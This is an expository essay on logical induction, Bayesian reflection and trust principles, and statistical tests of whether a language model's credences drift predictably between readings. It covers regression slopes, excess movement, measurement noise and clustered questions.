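A woman who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, and has no reason to favour one digit over another, might have a credence of 0.10 that it is a 7. Once she calculates it, her credence will be 0 or 1. Her expected future credence is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10, so she satisfies the martingale condition. But she changes her credence by reasoning, as Einstein did when he worked out Mercury's orbit, and conditionalization doesn't cover such changes.

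Her starting credence of 0.10 already violates the laws of probability, which require her credence in a claim to be at least as high as her credence in anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every claim implies it, including the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. She would then have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, her credence that it is would have to be 0. A perfectly coherent person would therefore already know every digit of π and could learn nothing by calculating.

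The Dutch book argument is just as demanding. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit if he knows one logical fact that the other person doesn't. If he has worked out that the digit is a 7, he can pay the woman $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is a 7, and she is certain to lose $0.90. Her loss shows only that he has done a calculation that she hasn't.

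*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) keeps the betting argument but limits the bookmaker's computing time. It also allows the bookmaker limited winnings, so a reasoner fails the test only if some such bookmaker can win without limit while risking a bounded sum.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction treats credences as prices. For every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner's credence in sentence A on day n, written Pₙ(A), is the price at which it must buy or sell shares in A that day. If its credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.10, it must buy or sell shares in that sentence at ten cents each.

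Meanwhile, a separate program proves theorems and adds them to a growing list, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The reasoner can use the list, but it also needs sensible credences in sentences the program won't reach for a very long time.

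A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n takes all prices up to and including that day's and returns orders to buy or sell. Only efficient traders count, which means a program must be able to write out the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't jump from buying to selling at an exact price.

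Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings on day n under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all such labellings, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem appears on the list, each share is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents on every further purchase. It risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. If it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, it spends $5. If "A or B" then appears on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10,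 even if nobody can ever prove A or B individually.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process, by giving an algorithm that produces it.

1. For any one trader, there are prices at which it can't make money. If it would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, then because its orders are continuous, there is a price in between at which it does neither. A result called Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Its total gain therefore stays below $1.
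2. The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars, for every whole number b, and stops it from losing more than that. It then divides the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The combined trader can't lose more than $2, and if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too.
3. Each day, the algorithm sets prices against the combined trader. Since the combined trader can't exploit them, no efficient trader can.

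Nothing in this algorithm resembles conditionalization, and in their 2017 paper Garrabrant and colleagues call its mechanism for updating credences "not very transparent". But the criterion alone guarantees that the price of every sentence converges, and that the price of every provable sentence converges to 1. It also constrains the prices of the sentences "the digit of π in position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could compute these digits in time. The price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.10 as n grows, provided that no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are unusually common or rare. When the deductive process eventually settles one of these sentences, its price goes to 0 or 1.

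### The four theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about how an inductor's present credences relate to its later ones. They compare prices on day n with prices on a later day f(n), where f is a deferral function. This means that f(n) is always greater than n and that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Because the time limit depends on the later day rather than the present one, f(n) can be as small as n + 1 or as large as 2ⁿ.

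The theorems cover sequences of sentences A₁, A₂, … that a program can write down quickly, even if finding out whether they are true takes far longer. They also cover sequences of quantities X₁, X₂, … with values between 0 and 1. The inductor's estimate of a quantity X on day n, written Eₙ(X), is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n". If n is 10 and the inductor is certain that X is 0.3, the first three sentences each have a price of 1 and the rest 0, so the estimate is 0.3.

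The quantity X can be one of the inductor's own later prices, because sentences of arithmetic can describe any computation, including the one that produces the prices. The inductor can have a credence about the result of that computation without running it.

In the table, ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows, and ≳ means any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero. The quantity 1(A) equals 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false.

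| Theorem | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future expectations (4.12.1) | Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)) | The present estimate of a quantity matches the estimate that the inductor now expects to have later. |
| No expected net update (4.12.2) | Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(Aₙ)) | Present credence matches expected future credence. |
| No expected net update under conditionals (4.12.3) | Eₙ(Xₙ · wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) · wₘ) | The first theorem still holds if each possible case has a weight w that depends on the later prices. |
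| Self-trust (4.12.4) | Eₙ(1(Aₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(Aₙ) > pₙ)) | On the supposition that later credence in A exceeds p, present credence in A is at least about p. |

The second theorem is the martingale condition, and it follows from the first when X is 1(A). On its own, it would allow credences that are right on average but that the inductor has no reason to trust. The third theorem rules this out. The weight w can be any number between 0 and 1 that a continuous formula produces from the prices, so it can pick out the cases in which the later estimate is high. If w is 1 when the later estimate of X exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise, ignoring borderline cases, then dividing both sides by the expected value of w gives

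Eₙ(X, given that Eₘ(X) > 0.7) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(X), given that Eₘ(X) > 0.7).

A logical inductor's present estimate, conditional on its later estimate being high, is as high as the later estimate it expects under the same condition. This is close to van Fraassen's reflection principle, but it conditions on a range of later estimates instead of a single one.

The self-trust theorem follows from the third theorem. Ind is a continuous version of the test for whether the later credence is above p. It is 0 when the later credence is at or below p, rises linearly to 1 at p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. The small margin δ can shrink as n grows. With p = 0.70 and δ = 0.02, Ind is 0 at a later credence of 0.70, 0.5 at 0.71, and 1 at 0.72 or more. If we use Ind as the weight in the third theorem and 1(A) as the quantity, the right-hand side is the expected value of the product of Ind and the later credence.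 Ind is above 0 only when the later credence is above p, so this expected value is at least p times the expected value of Ind. Applying the self-trust theorem to the negation of A shows that, on the supposition that later credence in A is below some value, present credence in A is at most about that value.

### Buying before a predictable rise

We can see why the martingale condition holds for logical inductors by imagining a trader who buys today what will predictably cost more later. Suppose that on day n, a sentence A trades at $0.50, but the inductor's estimate of its price on day m is $0.60. The trader buys one share in A and sells a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "the price of A on day m is above 0", "above 1/n" and so on. The price of the bundle is by definition the inductor's estimate of the later price, $0.60. The bundle pays out the price of A on day m,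 to within 1/n of a dollar. On day m, the trader sells its share in A.

| | If A trades at $0.80 on day m | If A trades at $0.30 on day m |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a share in A on day n | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Sells the bundle on day n | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Sells the share on day m | +$0.80 | +$0.30 |
| Pays out on the bundle | −$0.80 | −$0.30 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

The trader gains ten cents in either case. If gaps of this size kept appearing, it could wait for each bundle to pay out before selling another, and so make unlimited profit while risking only a few dollars. No efficient trader can do that to a logical inductor, so such gaps must eventually stop. The same argument works for gaps of any size, and for estimates below the current price if the trader reverses its orders.

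A full proof has to make the trader's orders continuous, for example by having the trader buy more as the gap widens. It also has to show that the trader can compute when to sell. On day m, the trader can check, for each earlier day n, whether f(n) = m. This is fast enough because the definition of a deferral function limits the time needed to compute f(n).

Like the bookmaker in the Dutch book for reflection, this trader needs no information about whether A is true, because it sells its share at the later price. In principle, someone could bet against a language model in the same way, using only its earlier and later credences.

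But the trader is exploiting a gap between the inductor's price and the inductor's own estimate of the later price. An outside observer would see only the prices, which could still drift if the inductor's estimates were wrong, as the doctor's credences did when she was wrong about her test. Another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, recurring unbiasedness, limits this kind of error in a logical inductor. Each day's error is the inductor's estimate of some later price minus the price that actually occurred. The running average of these errors comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it converges to zero. The same is true of the average over any infinite set of days chosen by an efficient, continuous rule based on the prices so far.

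Together with the second theorem, this implies that the same is true of the difference between the present price and the later one. An observer who found a simple rule for picking days when prices were about to rise could not count on it for a steady average profit forever. So the inductor's actual credences, as well as its expectations about them, have no lasting drift that an efficient rule could detect.

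### Why the threshold is soft

The self-trust theorem doesn't use an exact value or a sharp threshold because a sentence can refer to the inductor's own later credence. Logicians can construct, by a standard method, a sentence A that is true if and only if the inductor's credence in A on day m is below 0.50.

If the price on day m is 0.50 or more, A is false. So a reasonable credence in A, supposing that later credence in A will be at least 0.50, is 0. A sharp version of self-trust would wrongly require this credence to be at least 0.50. The exact reflection principle also fails, because it requires a credence of 0.50 supposing that later credence will be exactly 0.50, and A would be false in that case too.

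If the price on day m were clearly below 0.50, A would be true and traders could profit by buying A; if the price were clearly above 0.50, A would be false and they could profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in cases like this the price settles so close to the critical value that no efficient trader can determine which side it is on. For a sentence that is true if its price is below 0.80, the price approaches 0.80 and, by any efficient test, appears 80% likely to be just below that value and 20% likely to be just above.

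In our example, the price on day m will be about as likely to fall just below 0.50 as just above it. A sharp threshold at 0.50 would pick out roughly half the cases, and A would be false in all of them. The soft threshold gives these cases almost no weight, because the price exceeds 0.50 by only a tiny fraction of δ. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, and the theorem holds. If we lower the threshold to 0.40, the cases just below and just above 0.50 all count fully. Over all these cases, the inductor's present credence in A is about 0.50, which is above 0.40, as the theorem requires.

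Even without a delay, the exact principle contradicts basic axioms of probability if sentences can be about a person's credences in them. The principle is then that her credence in A, given that her credence in A is now r, should be r, which van Fraassen thought uncontroversial. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) prove the contradiction in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, using a sentence L that is true if and only if her credence in L is below 1.

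1. Suppose she thinks there is some chance that her credence in L is 1. Given that it is, the principle requires her credence in L to be 1. But given that it is, L is false, so her credence in L must also be 0. To avoid the contradiction, she must give no probability to her credence in L being 1.
2. L is false exactly when her credence in L is 1. She gives this no probability, so her credence in L is 1.
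3. The axioms require her to be certain of anything that can be proved from them and the principle. Step 2 is such a proof, so she must be certain that her credence in L is 1, which contradicts step 1.

Replacing the exact value with a range doesn't help if the range has sharp endpoints. Cieśliński and colleagues cite Catrin Campbell-Moore's proof that the following requirement is also inconsistent: a person's credence in A, conditional on her credence in A being one that will lie between a and b inclusive, must lie between a and b. They think the result for a single time also counts against van Fraassen's principle for different times, since a person may learn nothing between those times and have no other reason to change her credences.

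The argument makes the strong assumption that the person is certain of every theorem about her own credences. A logical inductor doesn't have such exact self-knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor becomes nearly certain that its price for a sentence lies in a given range when the price is clearly inside that range, and nearly certain that it doesn't when the price is clearly outside. They guarantee nothing near the edges. This small gap in its self-knowledge allows the inductor to have accurate beliefs about itself without contradiction.

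### Trust and Total Trust

Philosophers arrived at threshold principles by a different route. Kevin Dorst was interested in people who are unsure what their evidence supports, like the woman looking at the faint dial. The simplest form of his principle, Trust, is

P0(A | P1(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

for every proposition A and threshold t. The full version requires this to remain true when the person also supposes any other proposition B, with her later credence in A replaced by her later credence in A given B. Dorst and several colleagues later proposed a stronger principle, Total Trust, which replaces credences with estimates of any quantity X:

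E0(X | E1(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

"Deference Done Better" showed that a person satisfies Total Trust exactly when she would be willing to let her later self make any decision for her, whatever the options and stakes.

Suppose a man will inspect a painting tomorrow, and today his credence that it is genuine is 0.5. If it is genuine, he will recognise it and become certain. If it is a forgery, he won't recognise it as genuine, but he also won't notice the lack of recognition, so his credence will stay at 0.5. The reflection principle fails, because if he supposes that his credence tomorrow will be exactly 0.5, he should be certain that the painting is a forgery. But Total Trust holds. If he supposes only that his credence tomorrow will be at least 0.5, he has ruled nothing out, so his credence today is still 0.5. He should be happy to let his later self decide whether to buy the painting, since his later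 self will know more if it is genuine and will be no worse informed if it isn't.

The martingale condition fails too. His expected future credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so he can foresee a rise of 0.25. Someone can therefore trust their later credence completely and still expect it to be higher than their current one. Neither condition implies the other, since with the coin-toss drug the martingale condition holds but Trust fails. A woman who supposes that she will be certain of heads should still have a credence of only 0.5 in heads.

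Logical inductors satisfy soft versions of the martingale condition and Total Trust in the limit. The third theorem implies the martingale condition when every case has a weight of 1, and it implies a soft form of Total Trust when the weight picks out cases in which the later estimate exceeds a threshold. The man with the painting could not satisfy the condition in the third theorem. His credence stays at 0.5 when the painting is a forgery because he can't infer from that credence which case he is in. A logical inductor eventually learns to make this kind of inference from its prices, except when a price is too close to the edge of a range.

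Researchers can look for violations of the martingale condition by recording a model's credences before and after it reasons. To check any of the threshold principles, they also need the model's present credence in A on the supposition that its later credence in A will be high, which the two recorded credences don't provide. Counting how often A is true when the later credence is high would measure something similar, but it would require the correct answers.

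### What applies to a finite model

The theorems don't apply directly to a language model, because they describe what happens as the number of days grows without end and give no bound on how many days a gap takes to become small. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give such a bound in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and any level below 1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that level. Then we could determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price was lower than the program allowed for a provable sentence. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below some level less than 1. But no program can determine provability for every sentence of arithmetic, as mathematicians have known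 since the 1930s.

A finite record of prices therefore can't show that something isn't a logical inductor. If someone replaced an inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because any trader could make only a bounded profit on those days. So testing a language model for predictable drift on 10,000 questions can't show whether it satisfies or violates the four theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and nobody trains language models to meet the logical induction criterion.

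The trader argument is more useful for a finite model than the theorems, because it suggests a standard that such a model can meet or fail. The standard is that no predictor that needs little compute should be able to foresee the model's updates. The predictor is a rule, chosen by hand or trained on examples, that forecasts how the model's credence will change using only what was available before the update, including the model's earlier credences. The reason for this standard doesn't depend on any limit. If a simple rule shows that a model's credence will rise by 0.10 on a certain kind of question, someone could have applied the rule and added the 0.10 at the start, with very little extra compute.

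The predictor has to use little computation because one that uses a lot could foresee reasonable updates. A computer that has already calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can predict that the woman's credence will go from 0.10 to 1, but she did nothing wrong by starting at 0.10. Similarly, a much larger language model might solve a problem and correctly predict how a smaller one's credence will change. The prediction would reflect the larger model's greater knowledge rather than a failure by the smaller one to use something easily available to it.

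The criterion for logical inductors rules out only traders whose winnings grow without limit, so a single win, which may be luck, doesn't violate it. For a finite model, the natural substitute is to test whether a trading rule, chosen before anyone looked at the questions, makes a profit across many of them that is too large to be due to chance.

The theory doesn't determine how much computation a predictor may use. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definition of efficiency partly for mathematical convenience, and they note that a stricter one would give less capable inductors that run faster. A researcher testing a language model also has to choose which predictors to allow, such as a rule that uses only the model's starting credence or a small program that also reads the question. A model may pass when tested with the first and fail with the second, so she has to report which predictors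 she tried.

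## Turning the martingale condition into a statistical test

Anyone who tests the martingale condition has to decide whose expectation of the later credence to use. The doctor who was wrong about false alarms expected her credence to average 0.30 after the test, but a researcher who followed her actual patients would find an average of about 0.34.

### Three kinds of expectation

A researcher can ask a language model to forecast its later credence, then compare the forecast with its present credence. This test is closest to how philosophers state the condition, but the result also depends on how well the model can predict its own behaviour.

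She can also sample many continuations from the model, read its credence after each one and take the average. Because the model generates the continuations, its own probabilities determine their weights in this average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this approach in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They gave a model a series of data points and had it extend the series by m points. They paired each point in the first half of the extension with the point m/2 places later, and averaged the differences over 80 or 200 extensions. If the points are coin flips, this shows whether heads become more or less common as the model goes on. The average is never exactly zero in a finite sample, so they compared it with the range of values that a Bayesian model would produce.

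Finally, the researcher can average over evidence from the world. She records the model's credences on many questions, shows it news reports or test results, and records its credences again. As in the doctor's case, this tests how the model updates and what evidence it expected together.

If only the model's own reasoning comes between the two readings, the average is over text the model sampled, even if the researcher takes one sample per question and pools many questions.

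### What the credences alone can rule out

If people can have mistaken expectations about the evidence, almost any record of their credences is consistent with correct updating. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) imagines a large group of people who start with the same credences and each receive a separate signal. An analyst sees their credences before and after the signals, without error. Molavi proves that if there are finitely many possibilities and the group starts with nonzero credence in each, any set of later credences is consistent with correct updating.

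In his example, everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 in A. A quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain of A. Nobody's credence falls, and the average rises to 0.95. But they could all have updated correctly if they had held these beliefs about the signals:

| Signal | Probability they gave it | How often it occurs | Credence in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
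| Proves A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Refutes A | 0.4375 | 0 | 0 |
| Average later credence | 0.50 | 0.95 | |

They expected a refutation with a probability of 0.4375, and it never came. By their own probabilities, they satisfied the martingale condition exactly.

The analyst can rule out more by assuming a limit on how wrong people can be about the signals. Suppose they can misjudge the probability of a signal but can't expect one that never occurs. Then their starting credence must lie between the lowest and highest of their later ones. Molavi credits this result to Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. The group in the example would fail this test, since 0.5 is below both 0.8 and 1. If people must also have the right probabilities for the signals, Molavi proves that their later credences are consistent with correct updating exactly when the average of those credences equals the starting credence. When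 He et al. claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, they cite Molavi, but his theorem needs this extra assumption about the signals. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) doubts that anyone can test Bayesian updating in many environments.

Drift across real questions is still worth finding. If a model's credences reliably rise on a certain kind of question, it would forecast better by starting higher, whether the fault is in its updating or its expectations. To test only the updating, a researcher can generate the evidence and tell the model the probabilities, for example by describing a medical test and its true error rates.

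### Regressing the update on the prior

Call the credence before an update the prior, b, and the credence after it the posterior, b′. The update is Δb = b′ − b. He and colleagues fit a straight line to the updates across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The slope comes from the usual least-squares formula, in which a bar marks an average over the questions:

β₁ = Σ(Δbᵢ − Δb̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²

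Under the martingale condition, the expected update is zero at every prior, so β₀ and β₁ should both be zero, apart from sampling error. He et al. call the slope, β₁, the Martingale Score. If β₁ is 0.10, the expected update is 0.05 higher for a question with a prior of 0.8 than for one with a prior of 0.3.

They also considered predicting only the direction of each update, but rejected this because it ignores the size of the updates and gave erratic results. It would be the wrong test anyway, because the martingale condition constrains the average change, not the relative odds of a rise and a fall.

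The slope does not detect a drift that is the same on every question. If a model's credence always rises by 0.10, the slope is zero and the drift appears only in β₀. The Martingale Score leaves out β₀, so researchers should report β₀ as well.

### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a person changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes. They measure the movement in one step by the squared change, (b′ − b)². They measure uncertainty by b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when her credence is 0.5 and falls to zero as it approaches 0 or 1. Under the martingale condition, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, subtract one from the other for a single step:

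(b′ − b)² − [b(1 − b) − b′(1 − b′)]
= b′² − 2bb′ + b² − b + b² + b′ − b′²
= 2b² − 2bb′ − b + b′
= (2b − 1)(b − b′)

She knows 2b − 1 before the update, and the expected value of b − b′ is zero. The difference therefore has an expected value of zero at every step, and so does its sum over any number of steps.

Suppose a model's credence goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.7.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
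|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The model's credence moved a great deal, but it ended up only slightly more certain. This one path doesn't prove that the model is irrational, because a rational person who met strong evidence for A, then against it, then for it again could follow the same path. Her total movement and her reduction in uncertainty have to match only on average, over all the paths her credence might have taken.

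A single path can be suspicious if its movement is large enough. For a path that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, expected movement is 0.25. Movement is never negative, so the probability that it reaches 5 can't be above 5%, or the average would exceed 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use a longer proof to lower the threshold from 5 to about 2.07, and suspect from simulations that the true threshold is about 1.31. If A turned out to be false, the path in the table would end with a drop from 0.7 to 0, for a total movement of 0.83, which is below all three thresholds.

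There is no similar limit for too little movement. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and has a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without one. If he makes no gaffe, a rational observer's credence that he will win rises from 0.5 to 1 in many tiny steps. With a thousand steps, the total movement is only about 0.00025.

To test many steps at once, Augenblick and Rabin divide the average excess movement by its standard error:

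Z = √n × (average excess movement) / (its standard deviation)

When n is large, Z should lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of samples from a rational reasoner. But a thousand tiny steps from the politician's campaign would give a huge Z, because they all have the same sign. The paper therefore recommends using the test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, a rule based on simulations. It also reports the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty, which should be about 1. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% more movement than expected.

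If the priors average 0.5, the average excess movement per step equals −2 times the regression slope times the variance of the priors, so it is positive exactly when the slope is negative. Both results indicate that credences tend to move back towards the middle. Neither test can detect a model that always moves from 0.5 to 0.75, because the factor 2b − 1 in excess movement is zero at 0.5 and a slope can't be estimated when all the priors are equal.

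### Training a predictor

Opposite drifts can also cancel out. Suppose a third of a model's credences start at 0.2 and rise by 0.05 on average, a third start at 0.5 and fall by 0.10, and a third start at 0.8 and rise by 0.05. The slope, β₀ and the average excess movement are all zero, even though the prior predicts the drift. The same happens if a model drifts away from the middle on political questions and towards it on scientific ones. Augenblick and Rabin found a real case in which movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty overall but was too high early and too low later.

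The solution is to look for other patterns. Augenblick and Rabin note that the factor 2b − 1 is only one choice. If f is any function of the credences so far, then under the martingale condition

E[f × (b′ − b)] = 0,

because f is already fixed when the update happens. The same reasoning applies if f also uses the wording of the question, its topic, or anything else available before the update. A researcher can therefore train a predictor instead of choosing f herself.

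1. She divides the questions into two sets.
2. On the first set, she trains a predictor to estimate each update from information available before it.
3. On the second set, she multiplies each predicted update by the actual one and checks whether the average is above zero by more than chance would explain.

The average product is the profit per question that a trader like the one in the logical induction argument would make by betting in proportion to each predicted update. The test needs the second set because a flexible predictor will always find patterns in the questions used to train it. Suppose the predictor picks out 144 questions where it expects a rise of 0.05, its estimate is right on average, and the updates have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the mean update is then 0.20 / √144 ≈ 0.017, so a mean rise of 0.05 is three standard errors above zero.

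When the evidence comes from the world, a trained predictor may use information the model could not have had. If most of the proposed laws in the first set failed, the predictor may learn from those votes to expect credences to fall on all such questions. Training on earlier questions and testing on later ones helps, because the predictor can then use only what someone could have known at the time.

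### Noise in the prior

All these tests assume that the researcher reads the model's credences accurately. Suppose instead that each reading is the true credence plus a random error, independent of the credence and of the errors in other readings, with variance σ². An error that makes the prior too high also makes the update too low, because the researcher subtracts the prior from the posterior. High readings therefore tend to precede falls and low readings to precede rises, even if the true credences have no drift. For a perfectly rational model, the slope in a large sample is

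β₁ = −σ² / (Var(b) + σ²),

where Var(b) is the variance of the true priors. If their standard deviation is 0.25 and that of the noise is 0.10, the slope is −0.01 / (0.0625 + 0.01) ≈ −0.14. A model with a true slope of 0.10 would appear to have a slope of about −0.05, so noise can reverse the sign of a real drift.

Noise also adds 2σ² (0.02 in this example) to the average excess movement at each step. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives both biases and points out that He and colleagues do not mention the one in the slope. Independent noise pushes the slope down, so it could easily explain a small negative slope but can't explain a positive one.

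They correct the slope with an earlier reading. If b₀, b₁ and b₂ are three successive readings, the corrected slope is

Cov(b₂ − b₁, b₀) / Cov(b₁, b₀),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Under the martingale condition, b₀ can't predict the change from b₁ to b₂ any better than b₁ can. But the error in b₀ has nothing to do with the errors in b₁ and b₂, so it no longer creates a false relation. Statisticians call b₀ an instrument. If only two stages exist, a researcher can read the prior twice and use the second reading as the instrument.

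Akke and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that updates perfectly, with noise added to its credences. The ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 the formula predicts, and the corrected slope was 0.002, within the margin of error of zero. The correction works less well if errors persist for a while and then fade. For example, the same phrase might inflate two successive readings by a judge model but not the third. The errors in b₀ and b₁ would then be correlated, and some of the bias would return.

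To correct excess movement for noise, they estimate from the data how much to subtract. An error in one reading pushes the steps before and after it in opposite directions, so noise makes successive steps tend to go in opposite directions. They base the estimate on the strength of this tendency. But a model that overreacts and then corrects itself at the next step would show the same tendency, so the correction could also remove some real irrationality.

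Augenblick and Rabin doubt that researchers should always remove noise. If a person's reported credence jumps around because their actual opinion does, the jumps are a failure of rationality. For a language model, whether to remove noise depends on what the researcher counts as the model's credence. If it is the average of the numbers the model would state when asked repeatedly, the variation between replies is noise, and averaging four independent replies reduces the false slope in the example from −0.14 to about −0.04. If it is the single number that a user sees, the variation is part of what the researcher is testing.

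### Limits at 0 and 1

Near the ends of the scale, errors can't be independent of the credence, because a reading of a credence close to 1 has more room to be too low than too high. Suppose a judge model scores certainty as 0.95 and certain disbelief as 0.05, but scores less extreme credences correctly. A rational model with a credence of 0.80 in A will end up certain of A 80% of the time and certain that A is false the other 20%. Its average final reading will be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77, an apparent fall of 0.03. Across all priors, the slope of the apparent change against the prior is −0.10.

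An earlier reading can't correct this, because the error is systematic. Akke and colleagues repeated their simulation with many credences near 0 or 1, and the corrected slope stayed close to zero. However, they modelled the errors as random noise and did not simulate a judge that avoids extreme scores. It would be safer to check the readout first on statements that the model clearly treats as certain.

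Converting credences to log-odds, the logarithm of b / (1 − b), removes the limits at 0 and 1 but makes the martingale test invalid. The doctor's credence of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85. Once she sees the test result, her log-odds will be 1.10 with probability 0.28 or −1.95 with probability 0.72, for an average of −1.09. Her credence appears to drift downward, by 0.25 in log-odds, although her expected future credence is exactly 0.30. Researchers can use log-odds as an input to a predictor, but they have to measure the update in probabilities.

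Rounding seems to matter less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding every credence to the nearest 5% raised the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty from 1 to about 1.001, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.094. The size and direction of the effect varied with how informative the signals were.

### Questions that move together

Standard errors are too small if a researcher treats related questions as independent. Suppose she has 1,000 questions in groups of 20, with each group about a different election. One news report could move all 20 credences in a group at once. If the relevant correlation within groups is 0.3, the variance of her estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what the formula for independent questions gives, so her 1,000 questions give about as precise an estimate as 150 independent ones.

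She can allow for this by resampling whole groups when she estimates the error. Akke and colleagues had 673,702 recorded beliefs, but from only six datasets and five models. They therefore drew random datasets first, then models, types of prompt and runs within them, and repeated this thousands of times to see how much the results varied. She can also group the steps within one chain of reasoning, and the answers to a multiple-choice question, whose probabilities must sum to 1.

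### What the sign means

He et al. call a positive slope entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of one's existing opinion whatever the evidence. Akke et al. read a negative slope as overreaction to new data. Augenblick and Rabin show which errors in updating can produce each sign. In one of their examples, a person has a prior of 0.20 that A is true and receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal will favour A with probability 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32. They model four errors, in which she gives too much or too little weight to either her prior or the signal.

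| How she updates | Posterior if the signal favours A | Posterior if it doesn't | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Too much weight on the signal | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Too little weight on the prior | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Too much weight on the prior | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Too little weight on the signal | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

When her average posterior is above 0.20, she drifts towards the middle, which gives a negative slope across many questions, and when it is below 0.20, she drifts away from the middle, which gives a positive slope. Someone who ignores part of the evidence can therefore have a positive slope without favouring her own opinion.

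The tests also detect some errors better than others. Augenblick and Rabin simulated twenty signals, each right 75% of the time, and then revealed the truth. They varied the weight on the prior by raising its odds to a power, where 1 is correct. A power of 0.75 raised the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty from 1 to 2.44, whereas a power of 1.25 lowered it only to 0.90. Putting too much weight on the prior is the error closest to entrenchment, so substantial entrenchment could produce a ratio only slightly below 1.

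The table assumes that her prior was correct, but a positive slope can also come from a prior that is too close to the middle. Suppose a model gives half of a set of claims a credence of 0.7 and the rest 0.3. After reasoning, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the slope is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The first credences may have been too cautious, and the reasoning may have improved them by making better use of information the model already had. Or the first credences may have been right, and the reasoning made the model overconfident. The slope, like every other statistic that uses only the credences, is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires the correct answers. If 80% of the claims that started at 0.7 are true, the priors were too cautious, and if 70% are true, the posteriors are too extreme.

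## Which of a model's probabilities should be free of drift

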